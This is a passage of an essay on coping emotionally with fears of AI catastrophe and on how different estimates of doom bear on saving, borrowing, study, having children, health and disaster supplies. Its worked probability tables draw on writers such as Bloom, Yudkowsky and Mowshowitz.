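His objection depends on the probability. At 5% or 30%, a person will probably get through the next 20 years without doom, so preparing for death as a hospice patient does would be a mistake. The comparison fits better at 90%, although hospice patients usually have only weeks or months to live. But the commenter also said that patients should hear both the good and the bad before they choose a treatment, and that applies at any probability. A doctor has to mention a 5% risk of death in an operation, without telling the patient to prepare to die.

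In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom recommends that people accept how they feel about the situation while still trying to change it. Bloom compares it to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone else is terminally ill too. Almost any emotion is bearable, Bloom argues, and trying to push it away makes it worse. A person can grieve and enjoy a good meal at the same time. Grief is no reason to give up what is still good, just as losing $999,000 of your $1 million in a fire would be no reason to burn the last $1,000.

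The method borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments. It doesn't depend on doom being likely. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can be just as frightened as someone who puts it at 90%, and may need the method just as much.

In the guide, Bloom rejects trying not to think about doom, but objects to shifting attention only when it makes a person worse at dealing with the cause of the bad feeling, so the disagreement with Barak is less direct than it first appears. By Bloom's test, a nurse who has voted, donated and found nothing else useful to do may put doom out of her mind, because thinking about something else doesn't make her less effective. A safety researcher fails the test if she stops reading about a serious flaw in her own project because it upsets her. Postponing worry fits both kinds of advice, because the person neither fights the fear nor spends the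 whole day on it.

One reader of Bloom's guide thought it might worsen the problem it was meant to relieve. To this reader, repeatedly restating the case for doom in slightly different words resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people repeat rituals to relieve a distressing thought. The reader suggested spending a few minutes privately imagining that p(doom) was close to zero, to see that nothing terrible follows. This suggestion drew on exposure and response prevention, an OCD treatment in which patients face what frightens them without performing the ritual. The guide had already recommended that treatment for people who can think of nothing but doom.

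Fear can distort the estimate as well. Bloom has noticed that depression makes every prediction gloomier, and that certainty of doom can be a relief because it ends the strain of not knowing. Someone whose p(doom) rises from 30% to 90% during a bad winter, with no new evidence, should wait until they feel better before acting on the new figure.

### Deciding to stay calm

Yudkowsky thinks doom is far more likely than Barak does, but he doesn't think people have to fall apart over it. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, published two weeks before Mahajan's essay, he says that as a fiction writer he finds the character driven mad by the coming apocalypse a cliché, and he refuses to write himself that way. He also reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. He sympathises with President Truman, who was angry when the physicist Robert Oppenheimer spoke of his guilt over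 the atomic bomb. In Yudkowsky's view, Oppenheimer was making nuclear weapons a story about his own remorse.

Finally, he simply decides to stay sane. He compares this to how he sometimes gets out of bed, by picturing himself getting up in a few seconds and letting his body carry out the picture. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. In the same way, he refuses to picture himself breaking down when bad news comes, because he thinks people who expect to break down are partly instructing themselves to.

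He is careful not to turn this into a belief that he will be fine. He thinks the purpose of a belief is to be true, and that anyone who wants something good to happen should make a plan rather than believe it will happen. Barak's critics had made the same point about his title.

Yudkowsky expected almost nobody to be able to copy his methods, and he accepted that someone with a brain chemistry problem may need medication more than a decision. One reader recalled asking a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and said the friend thanked them two weeks later for helping to cure her. But the reader thought the same advice would fail for more than 95% of people in the friend's position. Yudkowsky also said he would give a different answer to someone who asked how to avoid *feeling* terrible, and he didn't consider himself much of an expert on that.

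Some people who expect superintelligence soon seem to feel all right. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* describes interviews with several of them. One was Matthew Gray, a board member of Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports people working on existential risk. Gray said he was born with a terminal condition called ageing and had since developed multiple sclerosis, so AI was only the third thing likely to kill him.

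Ozy objected that an average person of the same age could expect another 47 years, and that having only five would be upsetting. The interviewees thought this naive, because a car accident or cancer could always have cut those years short. They saw AI as a worse version of a problem everyone already has. How much worse depends on the probability of doom. If doom means death and the hazard rate stays constant, the expected 47 years fall to about 44 in the 5% case, 32 in the 30% case and under nine in the 90% case.

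The comparison with ageing also leaves out a consolation that many people rely on. Someone who dies of old age can usually expect their children and friends to carry on. One reader, who hoped their work would be remembered after their death, pointed out that doom would take that away too.

An ordinary life is only weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in doom. Another reader doubted that the interviewees believed what they said, because they had changed their lives so little, but even at a p(doom) of 90%, a person still has an 89% chance of surviving the next year, and will need a job and a home if they do. *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, a hostile blog post, says that worrying about AI looks like a pleasant way to earn a living, and quotes an interviewee who recommends enjoying hot showers and escape rooms. That may be a reason to look harder at what such people are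 paid to say, but enjoying hot showers doesn't show that they are insincere, since people with terminal illnesses can enjoy them too.

### When calm becomes an excuse

Feeling calmer may lead people to stop doing things that would help. *dying with whimsy* considers meeting the end of the world cheerfully, but adds that people may still be able to stop those responsible, in which case doing nothing would be cowardly and lazy rather than wise. A commenter replied that people can live whimsically and also work to save the world.

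People who are calm about AI risk can still act on it, but they may not notice if they have stopped. To check, they can ask what they would do this month if they were frightened, and whether any of it would be worth doing anyway. If the only answers are reading more news and sleeping less, they have lost nothing by being calm. If one answer is to report a safety problem at work, they should report it.

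Comfort can also come from a false belief. Bloom thinks humanity is in danger largely because so many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and therefore refuses to find hope by overrating a plan's chances. Bloom recalls Yudkowsky saying that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. If so, many people who say their project has a 3% chance may be treating it as a likely success to keep going. A researcher who has talked herself into believing that her 3% project has a 70% chance will turn down one with a 10% chance, although it is more than three times as likely to work.

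## What changes in savings, study, children and daily precautions

A high p(doom) affects saving for old age more than most ordinary decisions, because the reward comes decades after the sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Some people in AI safety now say the same about their pensions.

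### What a saved dollar is worth

Suppose savings grow by 5% a year after inflation but become worthless if an AI catastrophe happens. If h is the chance of a catastrophe within the next year, a dollar saved today has an expected value of 1.05 × (1 − h) dollars a year from now.

| p(doom) within 20 years | Hazard rate per year | Expected growth per year | Expected value of $1,000 after 20 years |
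|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0% | 5% | $2,653 |
| 5% | 0.26% | 4.7% | $2,521 |
| 30% | 1.8% | 3.1% | $1,857 |
| 90% | 10.9% | −6.4% | $265 |

A 5% chance of catastrophe over 20 years lowers a saver's expected return about as much as a small annual fund charge, and a 30% chance about as much as a large one. The expected value of savings still grows as long as the risk is below about 4.8% a year, or 62% over 20 years. On these figures, the RAND employees were right to skip their pensions only if they put the chance of a fatal war at nearly one in 20 every year.

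Expected growth doesn't settle how much to save, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. Suppose a person has $100,000 to spend over two periods, before and after the date when doom might happen, and will earn nothing more. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so that going from $10,000 to $20,000 is worth as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. If the person saves a share s of the money, their expected satisfaction is

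ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) × ln(s)

plus an amount that doesn't depend on s. Saving slightly more reduces present satisfaction at a rate of 1/(1 − s) and adds to expected later satisfaction at a rate of (1 − p)/s. The best share is the one at which these rates are equal:

s = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

Without any risk, the person saves 50%. They save 49% at a p(doom) of 5%, 41% at 30% and 9% at 90%. At 99% they still save 1%, and they stop only at 100%. The amount falls smoothly as p(doom) rises, with no sudden change just below certainty. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% who ignored the risk because it was "bounded away from one" would save more than five times as much as they should.

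The model leaves out interest, but including it wouldn't change these shares, because interest would raise later spending by the same proportion however much the person saved. In the model, someone who puts the chance of doom at 90% should still save, even though their savings lose value in expectation, because without the $9,100 they put aside they would have nothing to live on if doom didn't come. A state pension or the ability to keep working would make those savings less necessary.

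Younger savers face the risk for longer before they retire. If the same yearly risk continues for 40 years, a 25-year-old's chance of reaching retirement without doom is 90% in the 5% case, 49% in the 30% case and 1% in the 90% case. The best shares in the model then fall to 47%, 33% and 1% respectively.

Mowshowitz considers doom very likely if anyone builds human-level AI soon, yet he advises people to save most of what they would save anyway. That is more than the model supports at 90%. His reason is that money isn't only useful for retirement. It can also help a person influence what happens with AI, and he thinks cash could be extremely valuable in some emergencies. Retirement savings are also easier to withdraw than many people assume. In the United States, he writes, emptying an account early takes about a week and costs 10% of the money plus the tax due. A saver can still spend most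 of the money before doom arrives, but only with some warning.

### Whether people save less when they expect a catastrophe

In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), the economist Joel Slemrod found that the threat of nuclear war had a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in the United States, though he didn't consider his tests conclusive. A later version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), added several measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for predicting saving.

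Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 mostly rich countries between 1981 and 1984. People saved less in countries where more of them expected a world war. After he controlled for other influences on saving, a 10% increase in the share who thought war likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the private saving rate.

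That effect is too large to come only from frightened people saving less. Suppose everyone in a country has the same income and saves 10% of it. If a tenth of them become afraid and stop saving entirely, the country's saving rate falls by one percentage point. To lower it by 4.1 points, each of those people would have to spend 31% more than their income. The countries probably differed in other ways that affected saving, and 19 cases are too few to control for many of them.

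Data on individuals avoid that problem. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all, even after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. They also tended to report less favourable changes in their saving. The study can't rule out that something else made people both fearful and short of money, but its results are consistent with the evidence from whole countries.

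The effect on saving was apparently much smaller than people's stated beliefs would justify. Russett and Slemrod report that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%, which is equivalent to at least 6.7% a year. If they had also thought that a war would kill them or destroy their savings, they should have expected money earning 5% to lose about 2% of its value each year. Yet American households as a whole went on saving. Many people may have expected to survive a war, or not believed their answer firmly enough to act on it. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%, and anyone who had spent their pension money in 1983 still had to pay for their old age.

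### What interest rates suggest about investors' beliefs

If many investors expected an AI catastrophe, interest rates should rise, because people would be less willing to lend money they might not live to get back. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of AI making everyone much richer should have the same effect. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that people who expect to be rich later would benefit less from an extra dollar then, so they have less reason to save now.

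In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Either investors had good reason to think transformative AI unlikely in that time, or the market was badly underestimating its likelihood.

Low interest rates are better evidence against a very high p(doom) than against a moderate one. To make up for the risk alone, a lender would need about 0.26 percentage points of extra interest a year in the 5% case, 1.8 in the 30% case and 12 in the 90% case. Low rates therefore make it hard to believe that most investors put the chance of catastrophe at 90%. But so many things affect interest rates that nobody could pick out a quarter of a point due to AI.

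Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that different kinds of economic growth affect saving differently. If AI mostly gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them. If it invents a cure for a disease they have, they may want to save as much as they can to pay for it. Expected growth could then encourage even investors who take AI seriously to save more, and so keep interest rates down.

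### If AI makes everyone rich

Some people think saving is pointless for the opposite reason, that AI will produce such abundance that nobody will need savings. Suppose savings make no difference in an abundant future. Someone who gives doom a 5% chance and abundance a 50% chance then has only a 45% chance of needing savings, and under the two-period model should save 31% of their money. Someone who gives doom a 30% chance and expects no abundance should save 41%, so a hopeful person could have more reason to spend than a worried one.

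Whether abundance makes savings useless depends on who gets it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Households with more wealth when the AI arrives control more of its labour. People therefore compete to save beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. At such rates, even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% could expect savings to return between -2% and 3% a year.

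Maresca assumes the link between wealth and AI labour, but nobody knows whether it will exist. A government could instead tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds equally. Mowshowitz expects that preparation won't matter in some futures transformed by AI, and that starting with capital will be very important in others. Someone who can't tell which kind is coming has a reason to keep some savings, because having money does no harm if it turns out not to be needed.

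### Debt and houses

If likely doom makes saving less sensible, it might make borrowing more sensible, but only up to a certain interest rate. By the calculation for lenders, the risk justifies paying at most 12 percentage points of extra interest in the 90% case, and less than two in the 30% case. A loan at 20% above inflation is a bad deal in all three cases, though people who talk about doom often hear that they would be deep in debt if they meant it.

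A loan may also fall due before any catastrophe happens. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 90% over 20 years, there is a 56% chance that nothing has happened after five. Mowshowitz asks what borrowers plan to do in that case. Those who intend to repay the loan have to put money aside for it, so it gives them little extra to spend, while those who don't could end up in serious trouble just when money would be useful. He also warns people not to ruin their prospects just to prove to doubters that their fear is sincere.

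Mowshowitz saw people do this during an earlier wave of alarm, and mentions a report of dozens of cases. One of these people, Cate Hall, now admits that the beliefs behind it made little sense. Mowshowitz thinks people adopted those beliefs largely because others around them had, and he advises anyone who feels sure of imminent doom to check whether they are doing the same.

He makes an exception for mortgages, which offer low interest and favourable tax treatment, but he says only "maybe" to buying a house, because it ties up money and makes it harder to move. However, a buyer can live in the house from the first day, and so loses less if doom comes in year ten than someone who spent those years paying into a pension. At a 90% chance of doom, a person should still be cautious about buying a house that requires a large deposit and years of building work before they can enjoy it.

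### Study and work

On Thanksgiving 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to his family, "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". According to *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026), he thought AI was about as likely as not to destroy or disempower humanity before the end of 2030 unless there was a substantial slowdown. That is a hazard rate of roughly 16% a year, higher than in the 90% case. He presented the estimate as a personal assessment and has said he sees more risk than many of his peers.

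He also told his family that AI could disrupt plans for education, careers and starting a family within one to five years, and that if humanity survives, most of today's jobs could disappear within ten. A degree pays off only if there is no catastrophe and employers still want graduates, so a student has to consider both risks.

Suppose a three-year degree costs $40,000 a year in fees and lost pay, and then raises the graduate's pay by $15,000 a year. The table shows how much extra pay the student can expect for each dollar given up, ignoring interest and assuming the yearly risk of doom stays constant.

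| p(doom) within 20 years | If the extra pay lasts 40 years | If AI ends it after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.70 | $1.20 |
| 30% | $3.50 | $1.10 |
| 90% | $0.90 | $0.60 |

Raising p(doom) from 5% to 30% cuts the degree's return by about a quarter, while losing the extra pay after ten years cuts it by more than two thirds. Unless their p(doom) is very high, students should therefore spend more time asking what AI will do to the work they are training for than refining their p(doom). At 90%, this degree doesn't pay for itself even if the jobs survive, although a slightly cheaper one would.

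The table covers only money. A student who loves the subject and makes friends at university gets much of the benefit within three years, even if a catastrophe follows in the fourth. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and would hate the course has a good reason to do something else.

Students can change most choices about study later. A student who leaves after one year has spent $40,000 rather than $120,000, and someone who turns down a place can often apply again. Failing school exams can close off more options. The fifteen-year-old who asked whether exams were still worth preparing for has a 99% chance of reaching 18 without doom in the 5% case, 95% in the 30% case and 71% in the 90% case. A few hundred hours of revision make sense in all three cases, as long as there is a fair chance that universities and employers will still look at the results.

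It is harder to say what to study. In his advice for the worried, Mowshowitz recommended learning to code over learning other things, because it would help people keep up with AI, and if AI wiped out the demand for coders, they would have bigger worries. In December 2026, he remarked in *AI #197* that it might not be a great time to major in computer science. He had warned in the earlier guide that all previous predictions about which jobs would disappear had been wrong, and that warning seems to apply to his own predictions too.

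He gave sounder advice about timing. A person choosing a new career should take AI into account, but he wouldn't abandon an existing job yet, because nobody can tell when AI will replace it. Learning to use AI well in that job is worthwhile. It takes weeks and helps within months, so even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% will probably live to benefit. A ten-year training that brings no benefit until the end is a much worse choice for that person, who has about a one-in-three chance of finishing it before a catastrophe.

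(Someone who wants to work on AI safety itself also has to consider the effect on other people's survival, which is a separate calculation.)

### Having children

Jurkovic wrote that friends who had recently become parents worried about whether their children would live to start school, according to Webdunia's *‘2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI'* (2026), a Hindi news report on the letter. If the yearly risk stays the same, a child born today has these chances of reaching a given age before doom in the running cases.

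| p(doom) within 20 years | Age 5 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 95% |
| 30% | 91% | 73% |
| 90% | 56% | 13% |

Mowshowitz thinks people who want children should still have them. He argues that children make the world better even if it then ends, and that they give parents hope and something to protect. He would much rather exist for a while than never exist. The time children take doesn't trouble him much, because nobody can do creative work all day. He would reconsider only for a handful of people in an unusually good position to reduce the danger.

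If he is right about what a short life is worth, p(doom) hardly affects the decision to have a child. Parents enjoy a child's company from birth, while a saver may wait decades for a reward. The child benefits from the start too, and six good years are worth having even if a catastrophe comes in the seventh.

Many people will disagree, and may think it wrong to create someone who will probably die in childhood, when deciding against having a child harms nobody. For them, the probability of doom matters a great deal. If two people both carry the gene for a serious recessive disease, each of their children has a one-in-four chance of having it, and couples in that position make different choices. In the 30% case, a child has a 27% chance of facing doom before turning 18, so a couple who would refuse the genetic risk might refuse this one too. In the 5% case the chance is under 5%, and few people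 who want a child would be put off. In the 90% case it is 87%, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the couple agrees with Mowshowitz.

The comparison isn't exact. A sick child may suffer for years while other children are well, whereas an AI catastrophe could come suddenly and would affect the whole family at once. It could also mean that people permanently lose control but go on living, and nobody knows how good those lives would be.

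Nobody can reverse the decision to have a child, but a couple can put it off. A 25-year-old who waits five years will probably still be able to have one and will know more about AI by then, while a 39-year-old may not get another chance. Waiting is a risk for the younger couple too. If p(doom) is 90%, there is a 44% chance that doom comes during those five years, in which case they would miss the time they could have had with the child. So a high p(doom) can be a reason to start a family sooner, for people who think a short life is worth living.

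*When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a forum post about surviving lesser disasters, also favors having children, though its author wants to think more before becoming a parent. Taking that time seems reasonable for anyone young enough to wait, because the calculation can show how likely a child is to grow up but not how to value a life that ends early.

Parents also have to decide what to tell their children. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his own, just as he wouldn't hide the danger of nuclear war. But he thinks stressing to children that they may not grow up would upset them without helping anyone.

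### Health

Some healthy habits bring benefits within weeks and others only in old age. Suppose a 30-year-old who quits smoking now would live to 85 instead of 75. If the yearly risk of doom stays constant, those ten extra years amount to 8.8 expected years in the 5% case, 4.1 in the 30% case and about 12 days in the 90% case.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 30% should clearly stop smoking. At 90%, the extra years in old age hardly count, but quitting would still save money and make breathing easier almost immediately. Exercise and sleep also improve the coming months, so they keep most of their value at all three probabilities. Someone at 90% can reasonably give up a strict diet that they hate and that helps only after age 70, but someone at 30% would lose too much by doing so.

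These figures assume that medicine stays as it is. If AI goes well and helps to cure the diseases of old age, being alive at the time could be worth far more than ten years. Suppose someone puts the risk of doom within 20 years at 30%, and sees a one-in-five chance that, if doom doesn't happen, medicine will then give everyone still alive another 50 years. Reaching that date is worth an extra ten expected years if doom doesn't happen, or seven after allowing for the 30% risk, and someone who dies of a heart attack in year 19 would miss that chance.

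Neglecting one's health can be hard to undo. A person can start exercising again after a bad year, but a doctor may be unable to cure a cancer that a test would have found two years earlier. Even if the chance of doom is 90%, there is a 79% chance that it won't happen within the next two years, so it still makes sense to see a doctor about a worrying symptom. Mowshowitz puts staying healthy and keeping good habits among the few preparations he would recommend for a future he can't predict.

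### Food, water and cash

Jurkovic's advice to his family was modest considering how much danger he saw. Faisal reports that Jurkovic told them to keep about two weeks of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking stopped working.

*When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* explains that supplies help only in a disaster that disrupts normal life but leaves people alive, such as a pandemic or cyberattack carried out with the help of AI. Jurkovic estimated a 5% to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, but this included AI taking over as well as severe disruption to everyday life. Only the chance of a disaster that people could survive is a reason to store food.

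Suppose supplies cost a household $300 and last five years, and the household would pay $6,000 to avoid two weeks without them. They are worth buying if the chance of needing them in that time is above 5%. If the family eats the food before it spoils and replaces it, the cost might be only $50, and a chance of less than 1% would be enough. Doom might happen before any smaller disaster, but over five years even a p(doom) of 90% raises the first threshold only from 5% to under 7%. The same advice suits all three running cases, and the risk of a storm or a long power cut is reason enough for many households to buy supplies.

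The forum post recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then going back to helping prevent the worst outcomes. *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* suggests storing one or two weeks of food, water, medicine and batteries. People with plenty of space and money could store enough for a month or two, but the extra benefit is less clear. A household that buys too much food can eat it or give it away, so little is wasted.

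In *Your Supplies Probably Won't Be Stolen in a Disaster*, the blogger jefftk finds that people in past disasters mostly helped each other or kept to themselves. Before looking at those cases, he had found it plausible that storing food is pointless because stronger neighbours would take it, as some people believe. The disasters were usually local, with help on its way from elsewhere. People might behave worse if an attack stopped food deliveries across a whole continent for months, but two weeks of food wouldn't be enough for that anyway.

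Other precautions take even less effort. The forum post warns that AI will make it easier to impersonate people, and a family can agree on a password in five minutes to check that a caller asking for money is a relative. In December 2026, *AI #197* told readers to upgrade to encryption that can resist quantum computers, after US agencies and large technology companies had called for a rapid move to it. For most people this means installing software updates when they appear. When someone asked Mowshowitz for preparations that nobody would regret, like stocking up on canned goods, he replied that there were none beyond those people should have made anyway.

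### Losing a job without savings

Several of Barak's young readers worried less about extinction than about having no work. They had a good reason to object to advice centred on doom, because extinction would take everything from rich and poor alike, while losing a job does much more harm to someone who has just started out.

Suppose a 50-year-old with $100,000 in savings and a 22-year-old with $3,000 both lose their jobs for a year, and each spends $3,000 a month. The 50-year-old uses up about a third of their savings, while the 22-year-old runs out of money after the first month. If the 22-year-old has a 30% chance of being out of work for a year in the next five years, that is more than 20 times the chance of doom over the same period in the 5% case, and about three and a half times the chance in the 30% case. In the 90% case doom is more likely, at 44%, but the 22-year-old can do far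 more to prepare for unemployment than for doom.

Their first savings should therefore go somewhere they can reach quickly, before they put much into a pension. Money that someone may need within a year keeps nearly all its value in the 5% and 30% cases, and 89% in the 90% case. Someone unsure of their job should also be careful about large debts, long leases and expensive courses that lead to only one kind of work. These choices protect against a bad year whatever causes it, so the person doesn't have to predict what AI will do.

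A young person on a low wage may have nothing left to save. Even $100 a month comes to $2,400 in two years, less than one month's spending in the example. If Maresca is right that wealth will decide who controls AI labour, people who own nothing when AI takes their jobs will lose their wages and get little of the income that replaces them. Their plans might then depend less on the risk of catastrophe than on how a society with little paid work would share its income.

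Careful budgeting would not solve that problem, because ten years without work would cost the 22-year-old $360,000 in living expenses, which almost nobody that age could have saved. Only governments can insure people against unemployment on that scale, through benefits or a share of the income from AI, and they would have to set this up before most people lost their wages.
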